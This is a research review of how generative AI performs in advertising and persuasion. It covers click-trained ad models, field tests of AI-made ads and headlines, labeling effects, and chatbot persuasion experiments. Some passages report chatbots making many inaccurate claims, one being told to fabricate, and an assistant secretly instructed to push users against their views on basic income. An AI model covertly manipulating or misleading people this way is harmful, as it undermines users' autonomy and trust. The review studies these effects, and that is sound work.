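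### What old clicks can't teach

Meta's reward model learned only from texts that advertisers had chosen to run, so, like the brain models, it is least reliable for the most original content. The penalty for drift steers AdLlama away from original ads, including any that would do better. Showing unusual ads to real readers would supply the missing data, but advertisers would have to pay for the ads that failed.

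Past clicks also came from a market in which advertisers wrote their own texts. If a question in the first line won clicks when few ads had one, the reward model will score questions higher, and thousands of advertisers may then receive similar suggestions. Wang and colleagues note that people respond less to an ad text they see repeatedly. The method can therefore make the patterns it learned less effective, and a model trained only once would keep using them.

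## Do generated ads and headlines beat human ones?

Meta's test of AdLlama compared two AI models, so it couldn't show whether either wrote better ads than people do. Several field studies have compared generated ads with human ones, mostly using ordinary image and text models not trained on clicks. The generated ads got from 28% fewer clicks to as much as 50% more, depending partly on the model and on the human ads they were compared with.

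### New ads and edited ads

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose ran ads for cosmetics and beauty products on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites, apps and videos. They compared ads by human experts, expert ads edited by an image model, and ads the model made from scratch, according to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025). The edits replaced the background or a face, for example (The Decoder, *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*).

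According to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, the campaign's ten versions received 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks. The click-through rate was 3.73% for the expert ads and 4.44% for the wholly generated ads, which is 19% higher. Edited ads did not significantly beat the expert ones, and in a lab experiment they tended to lower people's intention to buy. *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same pattern in lab experiments and existing data.

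One explanation, which Lee and colleagues favor, is that a model that creates an ad from scratch has more possible images to search, because it can change everything at once. A model that edits an expert's ad but keeps the layout and product can only produce images that resemble the original. When the model was also free to redesign the product's packaging, the CTR rose by about another 15%.

However, a larger space guarantees only that its best image is at least as good as the smaller space's best. The experiment compared the average performance of a few images from each space, and a larger space can contain more bad images. The edits may also have been poor. People in the lab found them less realistic than the originals, and a badly blended background would put off viewers. The experts had designed each ad as a whole, so changing one part could easily spoil it.

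An older test with text ads had the opposite result. A later version of *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) describes twenty health ads that ran on Microsoft's advertising platform in spring 2020. Ads that a model wrote from scratch got about 28% fewer clicks than human-written ads, while a model's rewrites of human ads got 32% more. The test was tiny, and both results were only just statistically significant. If the size of the search space determined which method worked better, the rewrites should have done worse than the ads written from scratch. The model's skill at each task probably matters more. Early language models were better at rephrasing ads than at inventing them, while the image model Lee and colleagues used seems to have been better at composing pictures than at retouching them.

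### Sibling ads on Taboola

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data. The researchers worked with Taboola, which places ads on news sites such as MSN and NBC News. In July 2023 Taboola gave its advertisers a free tool that generates images with Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model. The full dataset covers 73 days, 305,121 ads and 16.4 billion impressions.

Advertisers chose whether to use the tool, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Exner and colleagues therefore looked for "sibling ads", which the same advertiser had created on the same day, for the same campaign and linking to the same web page. Each set had to include at least one generated image and one human-made image. Because advertisers keep successful ads running for longer, the researchers stopped counting a whole set as soon as any ad in it stopped running. This left 4,633 ads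 in 1,186 sets, from 202 advertisers.

Overall, the generated images in these sets had a CTR of 0.76%, 17% higher than the 0.65% for human-made ones. But when the researchers compared each image only with its siblings, generated images had a CTR about 7% lower, or 4% lower after further adjustments for factors such as the ad's wording. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from about −13% to +6%.

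Generated images can have a higher pooled CTR than human-made ones even if the two kinds are equally good. Suppose one campaign has a CTR of 1% and another 0.5%, whichever kind of image they use, and each campaign gets 100,000 impressions. If generated images get three quarters of the impressions in the first campaign and one quarter in the second, their pooled CTR is 0.875%, while that of human-made images is 0.625%. The whole gap arises because generated images were shown more in the campaign with the higher CTR.

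Sibling ads remove that problem, but comparing them isn't a randomized trial, because the image a reader saw wasn't decided by chance alone. The advertiser chose which of the tool's images to run, and Taboola's software decided who saw each ad. Generated images got an estimated 27% fewer impressions per day than their siblings (p = 0.06). That difference may be due to chance, or the two kinds of image may have reached different readers. Some of the "human-made" images could also have come from other AI tools.

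### Images that don't look generated

Exner and colleagues had five online workers rate how likely each image was to be AI-made. The workers rated 59% of the generated images as human-made or weren't sure, and mistook 25% of the human-made images for AI. The raw CTRs were as follows:

| | Looks human-made, or raters unsure | Looks AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

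These figures mix campaigns, like the raw totals, but generated images that looked human-made also did better in the sibling comparison. Let s be an image's rating, from 0 for "definitely human-made" to 1 for "definitely AI-generated". The fitted advantage of a generated image over a human-made image with the same rating, measured in log-odds of a click, is

0.287 − 0.518 × s.

At a rating of s = 0, the generated image gets about 33% more clicks per impression than the human-made one. This advantage falls to about 3% at s = 0.49, the average rating of the generated images, and disappears at s = 0.55. At s = 1, the generated image gets about 21% fewer clicks per impression.

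Readers may avoid some ads because they suspect AI made them, or because of flaws like garish colors and garbled lettering, which can make an image look artificial but also put off readers who never think about where it came from. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned images to look more or less artificial. Either way, dropping the artificial-looking images should help an advertiser, who would then still be selecting content, but from a pool that a model generated.

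Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from generated images. "Ad arbitrage" advertisers, who buy clicks and profit from ads on the pages those clicks lead to, got significantly lower CTRs with generated images. Exner and colleagues suggest that this is because these companies had already optimized their human-made ads.

In December 2025, Exner and colleagues released a retitled version of the paper with a fifth author. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports that it covers more than 500 million impressions and about three million clicks. In the January 2025 paper, the sibling ads had 370 million impressions out of the full 16.4 billion. But the central comparison still uses 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, according to the slides in *AI in disguise* by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), so the new version shouldn't count as a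 second study. It does add a small test of image models from 2024 and 2025. Their pictures were more convincing, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, but people still recognized some of them as artificial.

### One photograph against several banners

Hartmann, Exner and Samuel Domdey reported a much larger lead in *The Power of Generative Marketing*. In their field study of more than 173,000 impressions, generated banners had a click-through rate up to 50% higher than that of a human-made image, a professional stock photograph. 121WATT, a German marketing company, says in its summary, *Zusammenfassung* (2024), that it supported the field study with expertise and money.

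The "up to 50%" figure is for the most successful generated banner. Suppose a test includes ten generated banners and one photograph, and both kinds are equally good on average. A generated banner will rank first ten times out of eleven. If the true CTRs have a spread of 20%, the best banner will beat the average photograph by about 31%, and noise in the click counts will make its measured lead larger. The single photograph may also have been a poor one. The study shows that generated banners can compete with stock photography, but not how much better the typical one is.

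Advertisers can generate ten banners cheaply, test them and keep the winner. Any gain would then come from testing more versions, which a photographer with ten pictures could also do. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts and measure both winners again on new viewers.

People can also make ads together with a model. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people worked in human pairs and others with an AI agent. The researchers then ran the ads on X for 20 days, with 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Ads from the human–AI teams had 1–2% lower odds of a click than those from human pairs, which is within the margin of error of at least 4.5% for that many clicks. Viewing time didn't differ either. An AI judge had rated the human–AI teams' text more highly and predicted that those ads would get more clicks.

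Survey answers can also be a poor guide to clicks. In one study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred model-made ads to human-made ones 59.1% of the time, but the study didn't measure clicks.

### Headlines

The headline experiments provide less evidence about whether models write better than people, because the models in *LOLA* only chose among headlines that Upworthy's staff had written. GPT-4 picked the winning headline in 38–40% of tests, and a smaller model trained on earlier tests did so in 47%, compared with 33% for random guessing. People were no better than chance at picking the catchier of two headlines, even when the click-through rates clearly differed.

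In simulations on the Upworthy data, combining weak predictions with live testing produced 4–5% more clicks than a standard A/B test when there was plenty of traffic, and 8–9% more when there was little. The gain came from choosing better among existing headlines.

Models' first attempts at writing can be dull. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports catchiness scores of only 12–25% for a model without special training. Training on the results of headline tests fixes this, but it also raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, according to *From What Works to Why It Works*. The researchers then gave the model tested explanations of why headlines work, such as leaving a gap in what the reader knows. Human raters preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from ordinary training. Both sets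 came from models and the raters weren't ordinary readers, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would beat the editors' headlines in a live test.

Newsrooms have tested AI-written headlines on real readers. Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing software with a built-in AI writer, analyzed tests from January to June 2025 in *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*. In tests that included AI headlines, those headlines won 27% of the time and the originals won 26%. Chartbeat doesn't say how many headlines of each kind competed, and in a test with three AI headlines and one original, AI would have three chances to win. Staff also flagged AI headlines by hand, so some could be in the wrong group.

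Chartbeat puts more emphasis on another comparison, in which CTR rose by an average of 32% in tests with AI headlines and 6% in other tests. But newsrooms chose which stories to use AI for, and the two groups of tests may have differed in other ways, such as the number of headlines tried.

*Let AI Entertain You* (2023) found that email subject lines from ChatGPT, with no extra training, led to 6.5% fewer visits than those from a simple rule. Telling ChatGPT to extract its wording from the source text cut the loss to 2.8%. Adding a reward model to filter the results then turned the loss into a 1% gain.

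A model's headline seems to do about as well as an editor's original, which is probably closer to the average human headline than to the best of several. Judging by the spread estimated from Upworthy's archive, the best of four or five of its headlines did roughly 9–15% better than the average. A model would have to beat the average human headline by that much to match the winner of a perfectly measured human test. Alibaba's model, which was trained on clicks, wrote titles that beat the human ones by less than 5%, and each product had only one human title. None of these experiments showed a model beating the best of several human headlines.

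### What happens when the ad has a label

Lee and colleagues also ran ads with labels such as "AI-generated". These had a CTR of 2.56%, which is 31.5% lower than the 3.73% for expert ads. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* attributes this gap to telling people that an ad is AI-made, but the expert ads were also made by humans. Isolating the label's effect requires comparing the same AI-made ad with and without the label. The label cut clicks by about 42% if the labeled ads would otherwise have matched the 4.44% CTR of the wholly generated ads, or by about 31% if they would only have matched the expert ads.

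Results from other experiments differ on how much labels matter. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School showed almost 700 people the same posts with different labels. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 points for informative ones. The label "AI-enhanced" had about half that effect. Participants also said they were less willing to like or share labeled posts.

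MediaScience, an advertising research company with its own AI video platform, found in a study of 900 people that labeling AI-made video ads did little harm. According to Marketing Dive, 69–70% of people liked an ad with a text label, compared with 63% for the same ad without a label and 56% with only an icon. The company measured recall and attitudes, not clicks. Most viewers didn't notice the labels. Without a label, 36% of viewers realized that the ad was AI-made, and the most effective label raised this only to 49%. Since that label changed what only about one viewer in eight believed, it can't have had much effect on the average, even if it mattered a great deal to those viewers.

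*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews similarly mixed evidence, including an experiment in which labels did not significantly change reported engagement. The size of the penalty probably depends on how visible the label is and how much people expect a human to be behind the content.

Since August 2026, EU rules have required labels on certain kinds of AI-made content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, already cites the 31.5% figure to argue against labels where AI poses no risk of deception, according to MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third*. Clicks could fall because people avoid ads they would have regretted clicking or because they pass over something useful, so the fall alone doesn't show whether a label is good for readers.

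### Large leads in small studies

| Study | AI-made content | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | New ads | Expert ads | CTR | +19% |
| Lee and colleagues | Edits of expert ads | Expert ads | CTR | No significant difference |
| Lee and colleagues | Labeled AI ads | Unlabeled expert ads | CTR | −31.5% |
| Exner and colleagues | Generated images, pooled | Human-made images, pooled | CTR | +17% |
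| Exner and colleagues | Generated images | Human-made siblings | CTR | −4%, not significant |
| Hartmann, Exner and Domdey | Generated banners | One stock photograph | CTR | Up to +50% |
| *Collaborating with AI Agents* | Ads by human–AI teams | Ads by human pairs | Odds of a click | −1% to −2%, no real difference |
| *Algorithmic Copywriting* | New text ads | Human-written ads | Clicks | −28% |
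| *Algorithmic Copywriting* | Rewrites of human ads | Human-written ads | Clicks | +32% |
| Chartbeat | AI headlines | Original headlines | Tests won | 27% vs. 26% |
| *Let AI Entertain You* | ChatGPT subject lines | Subject lines from a rule | Visits | −6.5%, or +1% with a reward model |

Among the display-ad studies, the two with fewer than 200,000 impressions found leads of 19% and up to 50%, while the two with millions of impressions found no lead. Selective publication could produce this pattern. If Lee and colleagues split their impressions equally among the ten versions, a gap between any two versions had to reach about 14% to be statistically significant. A true lead of 5% would then usually go undetected, and when it did reach significance, it would look nearly three times as large as it was. Journals and companies prefer to publish significant results, so these overestimates accumulate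 in the literature.

The pattern has other possible causes, since the studies used different models and products. Taboola's advertisers were also busy people trying out a new tool, while Lee and colleagues were researchers preparing an experiment. Several of the sources also have a commercial interest in the answer. Taboola uses its study to market itself in *Debunking the Curiosity Myth*, and companies whose tests went badly have little reason to publish them. Registering a trial in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. *AI in the Newsroom*, a registered trial due to end in August 2027, will randomly assign a newspaper's readers to articles by journalists, by language models or by both together, and measure their clicks.

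Some of the measured leads may also come from novelty. A generated picture can attract attention because it looks different from the ads around it, and that advantage shrinks as other advertisers adopt the same style. Alibaba's titles lost most of their lead when the company used them across all its traffic. Daviet and Nishimura's images also had a much smaller lead after 18 months, although the human competition had changed too. The Taboola data come mostly from the tool's first five weeks, so they can't show whether its images lost their advantage later. But today's image models are much better than the one Taboola used, so generated images might do better now.

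More clicks may not mean more sales either. A 19% lead in CTR disappears if the share of clickers who buy falls by 16%. That could easily happen with the redesigned packaging in the study by Lee and colleagues, because someone who clicks on a beautiful bottle may leave when the shop sells a plainer one. On Taboola, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in conversions per click for ads meant to sell something. They estimated that the rate was about 18% higher for generated images, with a 95% confidence interval from −5% to +46%. A large drop in conversions per click is therefore unlikely for those advertisers, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish a gain.

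## How persuasive are model-written messages?

A click shows that an ad caught someone's attention, but campaigns usually want to change what people think or do. Persuasion experiments measure that change directly. By 2026, they had shown that chatbots can shift opinions more than champion debaters can, at least among paid participants.

### How persuasion experiments work

Researchers pick a policy and ask people how far they agree with it, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random to a persuasive message or to a control group, which might chat about a neutral topic. Everyone then answers the question again. The persuasion effect is

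average agreement afterwards with the message − average agreement afterwards in the control group.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, the message group ends at 56 and the control group ends at 46. The effect is 10 percentage points, because the message group's average would have risen by one point anyway. Using the answers people gave before the message makes the estimate more precise, since people's answers differ from each other far more than a message changes them. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

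Persuasion differs from attention. A dull message can score well in these experiments because the participants have agreed to read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it. Roughly,

effect on the whole audience = share who take in the message × effect on those people.

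Most persuasion experiments measure only a message's effect on the people who take it in, while an attention exploit raises the share of people who do. If 1% of an audience reads an essay that shifts its readers' opinions by 10 points, the audience's average opinion moves by 0.1 points. If 30% watch a video that shifts its viewers' opinions by 1 point, the average moves by 0.3 points.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

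*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In these, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was about 9 points.

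The team varied the models, their instructions and their post-training, which is the later training that shapes how a model replies. It also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Up, when post-training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
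| Instruction to argue with facts, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so OpenAI's changes to post-training mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale would have. Scale had a clear effect only among the open models, which all received the same post-training. Among companies' own models, a tenfold increase in scale added an estimated 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

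Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them use more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions tested, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between setups, although it may partly reflect other qualities of a detailed argument.

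Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell to 62% for the newer GPT-4o when it argued with facts. Lying didn't seem to make the messages more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell a little further and it became no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may arise because a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of well-supported ones. The setups predicted to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of the claims in those setups were inaccurate.

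### Picking the best of twelve replies

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested adding search to generation. They trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. In the comparison group, the same chatbot sent a single reply without selection.

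Selection raised the persuasiveness of the two open models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained nothing in one experiment and only 0.8 points in another, where the reward model chose from 20 replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, so their best reply is closer to their average one.

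The best-of-N formula gives a rough estimate of what a larger search would add. If predicted scores follow a bell curve and the reward model stays equally accurate, going from 12 replies to 100 would raise the open models' gain from 2.3 points to about 3.6, and going to 1,000 would raise it to about 4.6. For the commercial models, which most people use, going from 20 replies to 100 would raise the gain only from 0.8 points to about 1.1, so more candidates alone would add little.

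This search was narrow because it compared replies written under one set of instructions. Choosing across different instructions would have given it more variety. Unlike Meta with AdLlama, the team also didn't train the chatbot itself to score well with the reward model. But a plain instruction to argue with facts added about as much persuasion as the selection procedure did for the open models, and it required no training data.

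### Single messages and larger models

Feeds mostly show people single messages, and model size seems to matter less for these. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 models wrote 720 messages of 150–250 words on ten US policies, and 25,982 Americans took part. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models in early 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those the researchers wrote themselves.

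The best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times larger than the biggest in the sample would add less than one point, and one a hundred times larger about 1.25 points. Larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that argued for the assigned side. The strongest models already did this every time, so they could not improve further in that way. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, cautions that nobody had trained these models to persuade, so models with such training might exceed the apparent ceiling of about 12 points.

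Persuasiveness varied much more among individual messages than among models. After adjusting for model size and issue, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a spread of 3.4 points among messages and 1.0 among models. At face value, the best of ten messages would have an effect about 5 points larger than the average message's, or nearly double. That is probably too optimistic, because small models sometimes produced off-topic messages, which widened the spread, and because effects varied much less among the political ads that campaigns tested in 2020. But a campaign that can already use a competent model probably has more to gain from testing several messages than from waiting for a larger model.

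Models are also more persuasive in conversation. In the levers study, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and chatting with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The levers study deserves more weight because it was much larger.

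### Models against people

Early comparisons found models and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. There were real differences between the results, since chance explains only about a quarter of the variation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

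Two studies in the meta-analysis reached opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues found that Claude chatbots were no more persuasive than videos, including 30–60-second campaign ads, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner in a chat window argued for a right or wrong answer. Human partners earned a bonus for persuading them, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. People chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. Accuracy was 70% without a partner, but fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and 62% when a human did. DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the human partners overall, although it was better at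 misleading people.

Newer models have outperformed human persuaders. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots tested in August 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, changed opinions on immigration more than a human advocate's video did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a range of human persuaders, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them chose the ten policies and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. People weren't told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

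| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. But the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

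The AI's advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read a lot. A caption or a 15-second ad has no room for 37 claims, so the lead over expert humans may not carry over to a feed. Readers also didn't filter out inaccurate claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion is only a proxy for a change in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with models would lead UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

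Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on petition signatures (correlation 0.05). Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If a company trained a model on survey answers, as the levers study trained its reward model, the model could get better at changing opinions without getting more people to act.

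In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

### Steady gains or a low ceiling?

Some readers think these results show steady gains from optimization. Better post-training, better instructions and reward models each made chatbots more persuasive, and within about a year chatbots went from matching campaign ads to beating champion debaters. Others see a low limit on how persuasive messages can be, because people resist persuasion and rarely give political messages their attention unless someone pays them to.

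The immediate effects partly support both sides. Models are now more persuasive in text chats than every group of humans that researchers have tested. But the 2026 models had an effect of about 13 points, no larger than the 15.9 points from the best setups in the levers study a year earlier. The issues and methods differed, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they show no sign of runaway growth.

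People can also learn to resist. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human partners started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. After people confidently rejected a wrong answer that Claude had argued for, they gave the answers it argued for 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human partners. A short warning before a chat may also help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

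Most of the change in opinion fades. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In the levers study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished after about 4.5 months.

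The effect lasted for months, so it is hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points, so a single conversation probably makes little difference to an election held months later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, if people choose to have them.

### When people can ignore the message

Few people choose to have such conversations. Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be about 0.04 points.

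They estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. But they assumed that chatbots work as well in real life as in surveys, while ads keep only 1% of their survey effect. If ads keep 14%, the median guess among the experts they consulted, ads would cost about $7 per voter, so chatbots could easily be the more expensive option.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose assistant for 3,160 registered US voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary assistant and had one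 openly persuasive chat at the end.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 point and 21 points. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the team had added economic news and suggested questions to give it more chances to do so. 40% of the targeted users never saw basic income mentioned.

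Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people reached, so limited exposure cut the effect roughly in half. The open chat's effect was still five times larger because the secret arguments were weaker. They ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and some of their effect had probably faded before the final survey. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

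The results favor the steady-gains reading for long conversations that people agree to, and the low-ceiling reading for messages that they can avoid or barely notice. A company that tried to close the gap by arguing harder could drive users away. Even with the subtle version, people rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also generated openly persuasive replies to messages from the secret campaign. A reward model trained to predict what users like scored these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the subtle ones. A system optimized for both persuasion and continued use would have to trade one against the other.

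How many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. So a generator that gets ten times as many people to see a mediocre argument would change more minds than one that makes the argument 50% more persuasive.

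## What does tailoring to each viewer add?

Most of the results so far measure how well one message works on everyone who sees it. A generator could instead use data about each person to write them a different message. Experiments have given only weak support to the idea that generation gains most from this tailoring. One might expect it to, because no human staff could write a million versions of an ad.

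### Only the fit is worth tailoring

To see what tailoring can gain, split the effect of message m on viewer i into four terms:

effect(i, m) = a + cₘ + vᵢ + dᵢₘ.

The common part is a + cₘ, where a is the average over all messages and viewers, and cₘ is how much better or worse message m does than that average across the whole audience. The other two terms depend on the viewer. vᵢ is how much more or less viewer i responds than other people do, whatever the message, and dᵢₘ is the fit between message m and viewer i. Rewording a message can't change vᵢ, so tailoring can gain only from the fit.

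Suppose half of a shop's customers are bargain hunters and the other half care mostly about quality. The shop has two ads, which raise interest in a product by these amounts:

| | Bargain hunters | Quality seekers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ad | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Quality ad | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Sending everyone the price ad raises interest by 5 points on average. Sending each customer the ad that suits them raises it by 6, so perfect tailoring gains 1 point. If the quality ad had scored 6 and 2 instead, the two groups would still differ greatly, but the price ad would be best for both and tailoring would gain nothing.

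The gain from tailoring also depends on how accurately the shop can identify each customer's type. If its data are right 80% of the time, tailoring raises interest by 5.4 points. If they are right two thirds of the time, the gain is 5 points, the same as from sending everyone the price ad. With less accurate data, the shop should ignore customer types.

Click records are often more informative about v than about d. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) found that people who had clicked on more ads were more likely to click on the next one. An advertiser can use this to decide whom to reach, but it doesn't help them decide what the ad should say.

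With many messages, the best-of-N formula for headlines extends to tailoring. Let σ_c be the spread of the common part, σ_d the spread of the fit, and ρ the correlation between predicted and true fit. If the sender knows the common part exactly, choosing one message for everyone gains σ_c × e(N) over an average message, and choosing separately for each viewer gains

√(σ_c² + ρ²σ_d²) × e(N).

If ρ is 0.5, tailoring increases the gain by 3% when the fit varies half as much as the common part, and by 41% when it varies twice as much as the common part. The value of tailoring therefore depends heavily on how much people's responses differ. People probably differ far more in which videos they choose to watch than in which arguments for a policy they find convincing.

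### Matching ads to personality

Tailoring became notorious after 2016, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target political ads in the US presidential election. Language models later removed the need for a person to write each version.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet" people. In the first experiment, 120 people rated which ad in each pair was more effective. People tended to prefer the ad that matched their personality for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the same three effects appeared but were smaller. The largest was for extraversion, where someone one standard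 deviation more extraverted than average leaned toward the extravert's ad by 0.29 standard deviations. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for different personalities made no significant difference.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) first tested ten real political ads from Facebook. A model scored each ad's appeal to people high in openness to experience, and participants rated how persuasive it was on a five-point scale. Each standard deviation of mismatch between person and ad lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit high or low openness, the effect was only 0.03, and with GPT-3 it was not quite significant. Using a simulation, they estimated that closer matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above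 the midpoint of the scale, and someone can call an ad persuasive without changing their mind.

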